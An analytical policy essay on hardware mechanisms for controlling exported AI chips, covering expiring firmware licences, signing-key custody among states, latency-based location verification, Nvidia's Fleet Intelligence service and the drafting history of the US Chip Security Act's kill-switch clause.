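An expiring licence is the only one of the five routes that supporters have worked out in public as a way to disable AI chips. They want it mainly for export control, because a smuggled chip would stop working when nobody renewed its licence. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip unless it had current firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence, which the maker or a regulator would renew periodically. CNAS likens the scheme to the product licences that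 unlock proprietary software, and insists that it needs neither secret monitoring nor an insecure backdoor.

RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024) appeared in the same month and examined such mechanisms and the attacks that might defeat them. It calls this approach "offline licensing" because the chip can check its permission without contacting anyone. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says RAND noted that the H100 already has counters for calculations, memory accesses, power use and traffic between chips. A designer could add logic that enforces a maximum set by the licence. Ansari considers this the cheapest approach but also the weakest against a determined owner, because firmware can access the counters, which engineers built for debugging.

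Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, gives the most complete account of how the lock would operate. Each licence is a small file that names one chip and contains a serial number, an allowance of work and the regulator's signature. The chip then goes through these steps:

1. It finishes its secure start-up and looks in its permanent memory for an unused licence.
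2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, and that the allowance makes sense.
3. It checks the signature. The regulator keeps a private key that makes signatures, and the firmware contains the matching public key, which can verify signatures but cannot make them.
4. If everything is in order, it records the serial number as used, adds the allowance to a meter and starts work.
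5. It reduces the meter as it works. When the meter reaches zero, it halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and performs no more calculations.

Petrie measures work in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor, because every AI chip can count them and they closely track time in use. The paper's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which is just under eight days for a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

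The serial number stops an owner from reusing a licence, but the chip must keep a record of used numbers in memory that the owner cannot alter. Petrie guesses that an existing chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of such memory. If each licence uses up one bit, daily licences over five years need 1,825 bits, whereas 90-day licences need about 20. On existing hardware, the shortage of memory would therefore favour long licences, which would make the switch slower to take effect.

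Petrie thought in 2024 that a maker could deliver this lock within a year as a firmware update, possibly to chips it had already sold. A foreign buyer's chip might therefore arrive without a lock and acquire one later, if the buyer installs the update. Petrie suggests that a government could encourage owners to install the update by making it a condition of future purchases, or that a maker could tie it to the warranty.

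An owner with a good laboratory might get around firmware protection by interfering with the meter or the check itself, although doing such delicate work on thousands of chips would be much harder than doing it once. Petrie's later design for embedded off-switches addresses this by scattering thousands of small security blocks through the chip. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as addition or the routing of data, and stops performing it when the block's own allowance runs out. The block generates a random number, and only a signed reply to that number renews the allowance. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits. Even 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an H100. A maker could build them into new chips but could not add them to existing ones.

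Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose a broader system, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee or flexHEG. A second processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. It could enforce many kinds of rule, including an expiring licence. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also proposes that each licence state the oldest firmware version allowed, so an owner who wanted to keep using the chip would have to accept updates as well. The licence issuer could then add new rules at each renewal, as well as disable the chip by withholding one.

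An air gap does not defeat any of these designs, because they disable a chip when it lacks a licence, and isolating the chip does not supply one. The issuer can send licences by any route, including email to the owner's staff, who carry them in. *Technical Options* suggests using data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, to bring in licences without opening a way out. Inward diodes alone would not work for the embedded design, because its blocks have to send out their random numbers, about 10 kilobytes in total. Petrie concedes that operators of isolated data centres may worry about other data leaving with them.

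These mechanisms are still designs. Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research, and cites estimates that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) agrees that enforcement mechanisms are still largely policy proposals. It also argues that full-chip kill switches are too drastic because they disrupt every other job on the system, and prefers hardware that slows particular AI work when needed.

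### An example with 10,000 chips

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, all with 90-day licences that start on day 0. If the issuing government decides on day 30 to refuse renewal, the chips still run normally for another 60 days, which amounts to 600,000 chip-days of work. They all stop on day 90.

If the company has instead staggered its licences to expire evenly, it loses about 111 chips a day starting on day 30. Half have stopped by day 75, and the last stops on day 120. The company gets 450,000 chip-days after the refusal, fewer than in the first case, and the losses start immediately.

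A company that expected a refusal could store licences in advance. With one unused 90-day licence for each chip, its chips would keep working until day 180. To counter stockpiling, Petrie proposes requiring attestation that a chip has used up its old licences before the regulator issues more. If the licence counts clock cycles instead of days, the company could also run its chips at half speed from day 30. They would then run until day 150 but do no more work in total.

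A power cut during this period could disable the chips, because in Petrie's minimal design a chip that loses power loses whatever remains of its current licence. A site-wide power failure on day 31 would stop all 10,000 chips 59 days early unless they had spare licences. The government would not have intended this, but the company would find it hard to distinguish from a deliberate shutdown.

The shutdown is reversible. If the government changes its mind on day 60, it signs 10,000 new files and the company loses no time. If it waits until day 100, the chips restart undamaged after ten idle days. This makes the expiring licence better suited to bargaining than a trojan that destroys hardware, but it also gives the company 60 days' notice to look for other chips, move its work or try to break the lock.

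### Stolen and lost keys

Anyone who steals the regulator's private key can make unlimited licences that every chip will accept. Smuggled chips would then run as well as licensed ones, and the government could no longer disable chips by withholding licences. In Petrie's firmware design, the chipmaker could issue an update with a new public key, but an owner who benefits from the theft has no reason to install it. In the embedded design, the public key is part of the circuit, so no update can replace it. Petrie therefore recommends using different keys for different batches of chips, which limits how many chips a single theft can unlock.

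If an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing key, nobody could sign another licence, and each chip would stop for good when its allowance ran out. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places to guard against this, though each extra copy gives a thief another target.

The key that signs the maker's firmware is the more dangerous one to lose. Somebody who holds it can write firmware that removes the lock or stops a chip with a valid licence, though they would still need a way to get it installed. Petrie notes that an attacker might not need to steal this key if they could persuade an employee of the maker to add a backdoor.

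### Dividing the signing key among states

If one government signs the licences, that government alone can withhold them. Several of the designs would divide this power by storing public keys for *n* authorities on the chip, which would accept a licence or an update only with valid signatures from at least *k* of them. Petrie mentions a two-thirds rule as protection against theft, and *Technical Options* gives the checking procedure, which counts each authorised signer only once.

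The choice of *k* determines who can cause a shutdown. If a chip needs *k* of *n* signatures to continue, then *n* − *k* + 1 authorities can stop it by refusing. For five states with one signature each:

| Signatures a renewal needs | Keys a thief would have to steal | States that must refuse to cause a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring all five states to sign protects best against theft, but it is the worst rule for anyone who fears a shutdown, because each state can disable the chips by withholding its signature. If any single signature is enough, no one state has that leverage, but one careless or friendly signatory can keep every chip in the world running.

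*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) tries to avoid this dilemma by requiring more states to agree to new firmware than to keep the existing firmware running. All the major states would have to approve new firmware, so none could impose restrictions alone. If they disagreed, a smaller number, perhaps a majority or even one, could extend the life of the existing firmware. This would prevent one state from getting its way by threatening to let everyone's chips stop working.

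The paper describes how states could abuse the arrangement. If three blocs hold the keys and an extension takes two signatures, two of them can make demands of the third. If one signature is enough, a state could publicly agree to a strict new rule and secretly extend the old firmware for its own data centres. A state that had learned to bypass the lock on its own chips could refuse to sign for everyone else's, which would stop while its own kept running. Another safeguard is a baseline level of computing that no authority can switch off. It would limit the damage from a refusal, but nobody could reliably repair a flaw in the baseline later.

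Shared signing could remove one state's power over licences, but only if that state can't bypass it. If an American company alone signs the chip's firmware, Washington could in principle make it issue an update that changes the list of signatories. Control of the firmware key would therefore have to be shared too, and the other states would need some assurance that the finished chip matched the design they had approved.

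If a chip could run with a licence from either the United States or China, China would have little to fear from it, but the United States would have no reason to want it for export control, because China could license any smuggled chip itself. Shared keys therefore offer little for the ordinary sale of an H20. They make more sense for a treaty in which both countries accept limits on their own AI work, which is the use the flexHEG papers describe.

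### What is publicly known about Nvidia's chips

Signed firmware is the only strong form of vendor control over Nvidia's data-centre chips that public documents clearly establish. Petrie quotes Nvidia's product brief for a version of the H100, which lists rollback protection and key revocation as part of the firmware check at start-up. Petrie infers from this that the H100 already has the main features a firmware-based licence would need, although it is unclear how much secure memory is free. The H20 is a modified H100, so it probably has these features too.

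In 2021 Nvidia introduced restrictions on cryptocurrency mining for some of its gaming cards, which showed that it can limit what customers do with a chip. Petrie thinks an expiring licence would probably be simpler to build, because it would not require distinguishing one kind of work from another. So Nvidia very likely has the skill to build one.

Nvidia said in its response to the CAC that it supplies diagnostics and patches "with the user's knowledge and consent". That fits what outsiders know about how updates reach a data centre.

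No public evidence shows a hardware trojan, a deliberately planted flaw or an expiring licence in Nvidia's data-centre chips. This absence of evidence counts more against an expiring licence than against a trojan. An expiring licence needs renewals, which thousands of customers would have noticed by now, while a trojan triggered by a long timer or a secret command would have given them nothing to notice.

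| Route | Who has to take part | Does an air gap defeat it? | Can anyone reverse the effect? | Traces | Public status for Nvidia's data-centre chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware trojan | Someone in design or manufacturing | Only if the trigger comes over a network | Depends on the circuit; the owner cannot remove it | None in software beforehand; the circuit stays in every copy | No public evidence |
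| Signed update or revoked key | The maker or a key thief, and whoever installs the update | No, but it gives the owner time to test | Usually, with another signed update | A file with the maker's signature | Nvidia controls signed firmware; no public evidence that it has used this to disable chips |
| Licence server | The software vendor, and a customer who chose the software | It blocks early cancellation, not expiry | Yes, within minutes | Contract, error messages and logs | Applies to some Nvidia software; ordinary use of a whole GPU does not need it |
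| Undisclosed flaw | Possibly nobody at the maker | Mostly, unless an insider or infected storage gets past it | From a simple restart to repairs at each server | Logs and malicious files; the flaw may look accidental | No public evidence of a planted flaw |
| Expiring licence | The maker, which builds the lock, and the authority that signs | No | Yes, with a new licence | Fully visible to the owner | Published proposals; no public evidence in chips on sale |

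## What location verification does and whether it could become a switch

A regulator could stop a chip by letting its licence expire, but would still have to decide which licences to renew. For export control, that decision would depend mainly on where each chip is, which BIS often cannot find out. The leading proposal is to locate a chip by measuring how long it takes to respond to a message.

### How a ping limits a chip's distance

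A ping is a short message that one computer sends to another to see how quickly it replies. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a system in which landmark servers, trusted computers at known places, ping exported chips. One check works like this:

1. The landmark server generates a random number, sends it to the chip as a challenge and starts a clock.
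2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has.
3. The signed reply reaches the server, which stops the clock.
4. The server checks the signature. If it is valid, the reply came from something that holds this chip's key.
5. The server converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

The conversion depends on the speed of the signal. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or roughly 200 km per millisecond. Scott Best of the chip company Rambus uses the same fraction for internet pings in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, and puts a one-way trip across the United States at about 20 milliseconds. If the chip is *d* kilometres away and the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the signal has covered at least 2*d* kilometres in that time:

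2*d* ≤ 200*t*, so *d* ≤ 100*t*

The result is a maximum distance. The chip is usually much closer, because cables seldom run in a straight line, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign. If signing takes 4 milliseconds, even a chip in the same room as the server could appear to be up to 400 km away, unless the verifier knows the signing time and subtracts it.

If a server in Singapore receives a valid reply from a chip after 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 km. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. Even a reply from Hainan, the island in China's far south, would take about 20, because it is roughly 2,000 km away. The chip could still be outside Singapore, since Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra are also within 500 km. If a second server in Kuala Lumpur got a reply in 1 millisecond, the chip would have to be within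 100 km of that city, which rules out Singapore.

Radio signals travel faster through air than light does through fibre, so a cautious verifier would assume the full speed of light and use 150*t* instead. The 5-millisecond reply then puts the chip within 750 km, and a reply from Shanghai would still take at least 25 milliseconds.

The owner can easily slow a reply, for example by sending it along a roundabout route, but this enlarges the area in which the chip could be. The owner cannot shrink that area, because the chip cannot sign a random number before receiving it. A smuggler in Shanghai could leave a decoy computer in Singapore to receive the number, but the decoy would have to forward it to Shanghai and wait at least 38 milliseconds for the signature. Grunewald told Transformer, in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, that officials can therefore "rule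 out that the chip is further away" than it should be.

Avellar and Grunewald also warn that smugglers could shorten the delay with private fibre and fast connections, so that a chip appears to be somewhere else. The 100*t* rule still holds because it already assumes a perfect cable, but systems that try to be more precise are vulnerable. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) explains that internet delays are not proportional to distance, so some systems estimate a location from past measurements instead of relying on the physical maximum. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one that picks the place that best fits the historical delays for all the landmark servers. A smuggler could mislead it by adding delay or by using a line faster than those in the historical data. A verifier who expects cheating is safer with the physical maximum, even though it is less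 precise.

### Where the check fails

A valid signature proves possession of a key, and a key can be in a different place from the chip. Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. A smuggler could then put the key on a small computer in Malaysia and run the chip in China, and every ping would succeed. Extracting thousands of keys would be laborious, but each chip can be worth tens of thousands of dollars.

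Tee and Happel propose identifying GPUs by their physical characteristics instead of a stored key. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small tests. Petrie and colleagues would keep the key but protect it better against physical extraction. They say this would make location checks much more trustworthy than they are on existing chips.

An attacker who takes over a landmark server can make it report false times without touching any chip. To handle this, *BFT-PoLoc* combines results from many servers, assumes that some may be false, and calculates how large the remaining error could be in every direction.

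An offline chip cannot respond to pings. Avellar and Grunewald note that pinging works only once a chip is installed and connected to a network, so it would not detect a diversion during shipping or storage. A smuggler can also keep a chip offline permanently. The verifier would notice that it had stopped responding, but broken chips, spares and chips in lawful air-gapped data centres don't respond either.

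Slow routes and sparse servers produce inconclusive results. If traffic from a chip in Kuala Lumpur passes through a distant exchange on its way to a server in Singapore, the reply might take 45 milliseconds. That would show only that the chip is within 4,500 km of Singapore, a range that includes Shanghai. Locations near a border need a closer server. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a 2-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi, which allows a distance of up to 200 km, would not rule out a chip in China.

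A test in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) gives some idea of how well timing can locate a machine in practice. The measured delays were consistent with the machine's true location and ruled out nine of 11 false data-centre locations around the world, but the other two remained possible. One of the 169 measuring points that responded reported an impossibly short delay because its registered location was wrong, and the analysis discarded it.

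Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers. They also report a successful but rudimentary prototype on Nvidia's H100. The closely related H20 could probably answer pings in the same way. The CAC's description of tracking technology as "mature" was therefore fair, at least for a rough check on a chip whose owner keeps it online.

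### What Fleet Intelligence collects and who controls it

Nvidia has built a location check into Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data centres. The owner installs a small program, called an agent, on each server, and the agent sends data to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia's *Get inventory report* lists what the service can record for each machine:

- its city, country and coordinates
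- its public and private internet addresses
- the type, number and serial numbers of its GPUs
- its driver and firmware versions
- the result of its latest integrity check, including the status of the GPU's certificate

The agent also reports temperature, power use, workload and errors. Nvidia says it collects only such machine data, which would exclude the owner's models and training data. An outsider with these records could still see how many chips a company has, where they are and how heavily it uses them.

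The service works out locations from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Such checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). In the 100*t* formula, 32 km corresponds to a round trip of about a third of a millisecond. That accuracy is easily enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but it might not distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait.

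Fleet Intelligence checks the identity and software of GPUs daily through attestation, a form of cryptographic proof. When Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026, attestation worked on the company's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on Hopper, the H20's generation. The service could still monitor an H20 without it. Hopper chips support attestation outside Fleet Intelligence, so Nvidia could presumably add it to the service.

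Owners have considerable control over the agent. Its source code is public, and owners can save its output locally to see what it collects. They also choose how often it reports. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, they can revoke the tokens that enrol machines and decide how long the service keeps their data, which is 365 days by default. A single command documented by Nvidia deletes the agent's credentials and stops all reporting. These controls protect an honest customer's privacy, but they also let a smuggler leave the agent off the machine.

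Customers can give an auditor or regulator an inventory report digitally signed by Nvidia. According to Nvidia's *Reports*, a valid signature proves that Fleet Intelligence produced the file and that nobody has altered it since. The signature does not prove that the locations in the file are correct, because Nvidia would unknowingly sign a false location if someone had stolen a chip's key and fooled the location check.

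The public design supports Nvidia's assurance that the agent only reads data and cannot act on a chip. Nvidia's *Architecture* shows the agent collecting measurements, assessing them and sending out the results, with no step that changes a GPU's settings. Because the code is public, outsiders can check this and could see if a later version added such a step. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling* quotes Nvidia's broader claim to Reuters that no feature in its GPUs lets "NVIDIA or a remote actor" disable them. That claim still depends mostly on trust, because outsiders cannot check the firmware inside the GPU in the same way.

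### From an option to a requirement

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as a way to keep data centres running well. It called the software an opt-in service that customers would install themselves, and emphasised power use, overheating and faulty parts. The dashboard grouped machines by site, but Nvidia did not mention export controls in the announcement. The software became generally available for free in May 2026.

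Nvidia then began requiring cloud providers to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to a report relayed by Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Providers could still refuse to join, but they would forgo that status.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The company now described it as a tool for verifying the location and identity of products for US export compliance, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia gave no start date, Voltgrid News reported. It also created a compliance chief position that will report to Huang and the board, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Congress was pressing Nvidia over China's access to its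 chips at the time, and Huang appeared at the Senate Banking Committee three days later.

The requirement weakens Reber's distinction between controls built into hardware and software that customers choose to run. The agent is still software that an operator can remove, but a neocloud that removes it presumably risks losing its supply of chips. Customers who run it to get chips are consenting in a fairly limited sense. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approved for GPUs.

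Nvidia says more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs are enrolled. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s was smuggled into China through 2025. The two figures count different things, and the enrolled chips are probably among the least likely to have been smuggled, because enrolment was voluntary until recently. The new requirement should bring in more of the companies that rent chips to foreign customers. But it does not seem to be aimed at Chinese firms such as Tencent and ByteDance, which run H20s in their own data centres, since renting out chips is not their main business.

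### Audits, recalls and hidden trackers

Nvidia says it will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that its products are where they should be. Inspectors can check chips that cannot respond to a ping, including those in air-gapped data centres. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for mandatory location checks, suggests periodic audits for such sites.

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but expensive and intrusive. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the smugglers put manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers on dummy servers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors, on arrival, check the company representatives' credentials against those the company submitted in advance, look for tampered labels and test whether the equipment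 works. They also suggest following serial-number checks with attestation from a powered-on chip, which a non-working replica could not provide.

Video inspections cost less, but an operator could replace the live feed with AI-generated video. To make that harder, the auditor can tell staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code they did not know beforehand.

BIS could also pick serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. If 10% of a customer's chips were missing, a request for 30 random ones would have about a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip. Owners already replace some GPUs because of faults, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake, so Avellar and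 Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk countries.

None of these methods follows a chip in transit, but US authorities have apparently used separate tracking devices to do that. Reuters reported in August 2025, citing people with direct knowledge, that officials had secretly placed trackers in selected shipments of servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips that they thought might be diverted to China. The trackers did not need to communicate with the GPUs. They could reveal a smuggling route but could not stop a chip from working, and a buyer who searched the equipment carefully could find and remove them.

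Still, the report gave Chinese buyers a reason to worry about deliveries. If the report is right, American officials had secret access to servers in transit. Hiding a tracker in a box is much easier than putting a malicious circuit in a finished chip, but someone with the same access could tamper with a server's other components or its software.

### What would turn a location check into a switch

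A location check reports on a chip and does not disable it. When a chip fails a check, the verifier learns of a possible violation, and the chip carries on working. But the system does give the verifier three things that would be useful to someone operating a switch: a reliable identity for each chip, a channel to it, and a reason to act when it appears in the wrong place. To turn the check into a switch, a designer would have to add:

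1. A lock in the chip's firmware or circuits that can stop or slow its work. The Fleet Intelligence agent could not do this job reliably, because the owner can remove it.
2. A signed message that operates the lock. This could be a command to stop after a failed check, or a licence that the chip receives only after passing one.
3. A dead man's switch, so that the owner cannot defeat the lock by unplugging the network cable.
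4. Someone with the signing key and the authority to decide which chips may run.

An expiring licence would supply all four, and the location check would determine which chips get a renewal. For example, a chip in Malaysia might receive a 30-day licence each time it answers a Singapore server within 5 milliseconds. If smugglers moved it to Shanghai, it would fail the next check and stop within 30 days. A lawful chip would also stop if cable damage forced its replies onto a slower route until its licence expired. Whoever ran the landmark servers could disable any chip by refusing to ping it, which might look like an ordinary network fault at first.

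Nvidia could deliver the lock in a signed firmware update, and Avellar and Grunewald say that chip makers could enable pinging the same way. Accepting an update for pinging gives Nvidia no new authority over the firmware, so for a buyer worried about a shutdown, Nvidia's control of the firmware is a bigger problem than the ping.

Fleet Intelligence could help an attacker less directly. According to the release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*, the service compares each machine with Nvidia's database of known security flaws. An intruder, or a government that obtained the data, might be able to see which machines had unrepaired flaws and those machines' internet addresses and firmware versions. That would give them a list of targets, but they would still need a working attack and a route into the owner's network.

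Supporters of location checks have connected them with remote shutdown. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, says regulators could eventually respond to chips in restricted places by "remotely locking down chips". It says this would depend on separate control mechanisms, which the chips did not yet have. A Chinese official who reads the proposal can reasonably conclude that some Americans see tracking as a first step toward remote shutdown. However, a good location check could also reduce the demand for a kill switch, because BIS could find diverted chips, prosecute the smugglers and cut off their suppliers instead of disabling hardware in another country.

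A different design would keep the chip's location private. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip with their proposed security processor could ping a landmark server without identifying itself, work out its own position and tell the regulator only that it was in a permitted area. But a chip that can work out its own location could also enforce a geographical limit by itself if its designer added a lock. Whoever could sign changes to the list of permitted areas could then remove a country from it, and chips there would stop working once they had installed the new list.

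## What US proposals require and what they forbid

American law could require chip companies to check where their products are, with or without also requiring them to add a lock. Bill Foster, the congressman whose remarks on tracking seem to have reached the CAC, wanted both at first. In early May 2025, Reuters reported that he was planning a bill that would give the Commerce Department six months to write two sets of rules. The first would be for confirming that exported chips were where their licences allowed, and the second would be for preventing chips from booting up without a proper licence.

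The second part of Foster's proposal would have been a kill switch, though he aimed it at smugglers. If it had required owners to renew a chip's permission to start, lawful customers would also have depended on the US government's goodwill.

The other politicians quoted by Reuters, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, supported verifying location but did not mention Foster's start-up lock. On 15 May Foster and seven colleagues from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, with Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, as its sponsor. The bill would make companies such as Nvidia include location technology in their chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). That requirement did not include the start-up lock.

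### How the text changed

Something like the lock seems to have survived in a list of subjects for later study. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, shows both old and new wording. The old wording, apparently from the bill as introduced, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification. The department then had to study "secondary" mechanisms, including ways to verify a chip's workload (what it is computing) and methods to "modify the functionality" of "illicitly acquired" chips. Slowing or stopping a smuggled chip would fit that description. The bill would only have ordered a study, but a Chinese official who read the list had some reason to think that Washington was interested in more than a chip's location.

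The numbering in the July draft suggests that the drafters were deleting both subjects. Neither is in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a version the sponsor prepared in August for the annual defence bill. By then the drafters had also extended the first deadline to a year. The August text was plainly unfinished. It required the department to report a study's results a year before the study was due, and a bracketed note read, "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

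The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute text of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) linked the bill's new urgency to the indictment of a Super Micro co-founder the week before. It reported a voice vote, but FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* lists a recorded vote of 42–0, and Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* gives the same figure.

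Three months later the sponsor, Huizenga, drafted another amendment to the House defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Its wording may differ from what the committee approved, but it shows how much the bill had changed since the previous summer.

| | August 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What the mechanism must do | Permit location verification | Reliably verify whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern" |
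| Steps before the first requirement | None with a deadline | Report to Congress within 210 days; proposed rule within 270 days |
| Deadline for the first requirement | One year after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Reports to BIS | Licence holders must report credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has the wrong user or has suffered tampering | The final rule may require a report when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has not been diverted |
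| Stronger mechanisms after a later study | The Commerce Department must require any it identifies | The department may require those it considers appropriate |
| Notice to Congress before a waiver | 7 days | 30 days |

Most of these changes give the Commerce Department more discretion. The reporting rule became optional for the department, but its trigger became easier to meet. If a chip in Malaysia stopped answering pings, its exporter could reasonably say under the August draft that silence is not credible information about a diversion. Under a reporting rule that the 2026 text allows, the exporter would have some time to repair the mechanism before it had to tell BIS that it could not confirm the chip's location. The chip would keep working in both cases.

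The 2026 amendment sets a slow timetable. If the president signed its text into law on 31 December 2026, the first report would be due on 29 July 2027, the proposed rule on 27 September and the final rule at the end of that year. The department would have until the end of 2028 to finish its first study of stronger mechanisms, then up to two more years to require them. It would repeat the study annually for three years, so some requirements could arrive as late as 2033.

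### Which chips and which mechanisms

The 2026 amendment covers chips designed or marketed for data centres. It identifies them by their export classifications and adds "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". The H20 stays below the performance limits behind the main classification, so it would probably be covered only if the Commerce Department considered it similar enough.

The requirement applies when a company exports a chip, or when somebody moves it to another country or transfers it within the same country. H20s already running in a Chinese data centre would not need a tracker, although a later resale might bring them under the rule. A "destination of concern" is any country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the commerce secretary adds.

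A "chip security mechanism" can be physical or can work through software, firmware or hardware. The definition lists four kinds:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site
- periodic statements by an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation the secretary trusts that all the chips are accounted for
- ping checks through a trusted landmark server
- any other method that the secretary decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has illegally diverted the chip

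The "attestations" in the text are statements by companies, not cryptographic attestations by a chip. An American company that relies on these statements must keep secure control of its chips, including their repair and disposal.

A company could therefore comply without changing a chip. An American cloud provider with its own data centre in Malaysia might certify its inventory instead of responding to pings, and an air-gapped site could use audits. Under the amendment, the Act also does not direct the secretary to mandate a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware, so a ping system would probably arrive as software or firmware.

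The secretary, not the company, chooses the mechanism, and may set different requirements for different regions and parties. For example, the secretary could accept paperwork from an American provider in Germany but require pings from a neocloud in Malaysia. Foreign companies in places with a lot of smuggling would be the most likely to face the strictest requirements.

The July, August and 2026 versions of the bill would also let the secretary keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user. The 2026 amendment would let the secretary demand the necessary information from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, distribution or physical security. Over time, this could become a register of American AI chips around the world. It would greatly increase Washington's power to track chips but would not give it a way to turn them off.

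### The kill-switch clause

The 2026 amendment specifies that the Act does not direct the commerce secretary to require any mechanism that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing means restricting where a device will work. The July and August 2025 drafts contain nearly the same words, so the clause remained through the bill's first year of redrafting, at least in the sponsor's text.

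The earlier drafts said the Act should not be read as an order to require mechanisms that "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The 2026 version weakens this slightly by changing the wording to "meaningfully undermine", which could allow an official to accept a small loss of security to catch smugglers.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from the campaign arm of an American AI safety organisation, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The clause it quotes as proof is a rule for interpreting the Act. It would defeat an argument that the duty to prevent diversion obliges the secretary to demand a kill switch, but it does not forbid the secretary from demanding one. A prohibition would need wording such as "the secretary may not require a remote shutdown mechanism under this Act or any other law".

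*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly describes the draft bill as "prohibiting any feature that could degrade cybersecurity or disable functionality without due process". None of the versions from July 2025 onwards contains such a prohibition or mentions due process.

The difference could matter under the Act. The later study must examine any method the secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use of chips, and an expiring licence is such a method. The secretary may then require "enhanced" mechanisms. A company would have good arguments against a kill-switch rule, because the Act's purpose is to detect diversion and the secretary must give priority to reducing cybersecurity risks when setting the enhanced requirements. But it might have trouble getting a court to hear them, because the amendment adopts a section of the Export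 Control Reform Act of 2018 that exempts most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review.

A government that wanted a kill switch could more easily require one outside the Act. The same list preserves the secretary's other enforcement powers under the 2018 law and any other legislation. BIS already attaches conditions to export licences, and Nvidia has warned investors that those conditions might one day include throttling. The kill-switch clause would not stop BIS from requiring throttling in a licence, because it governs only how to read the Chip Security Act.

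Congress could also pass another law. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review interview, reports that Foster plans to propose stricter legislation in the new year. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and somebody would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect. This sounds much like the half of the 2025 plan that the Chip Security Act left out. Foster has not introduced this legislation, and it may never pass, but he also cosponsors the bill whose supporters promise that it bans kill switches.

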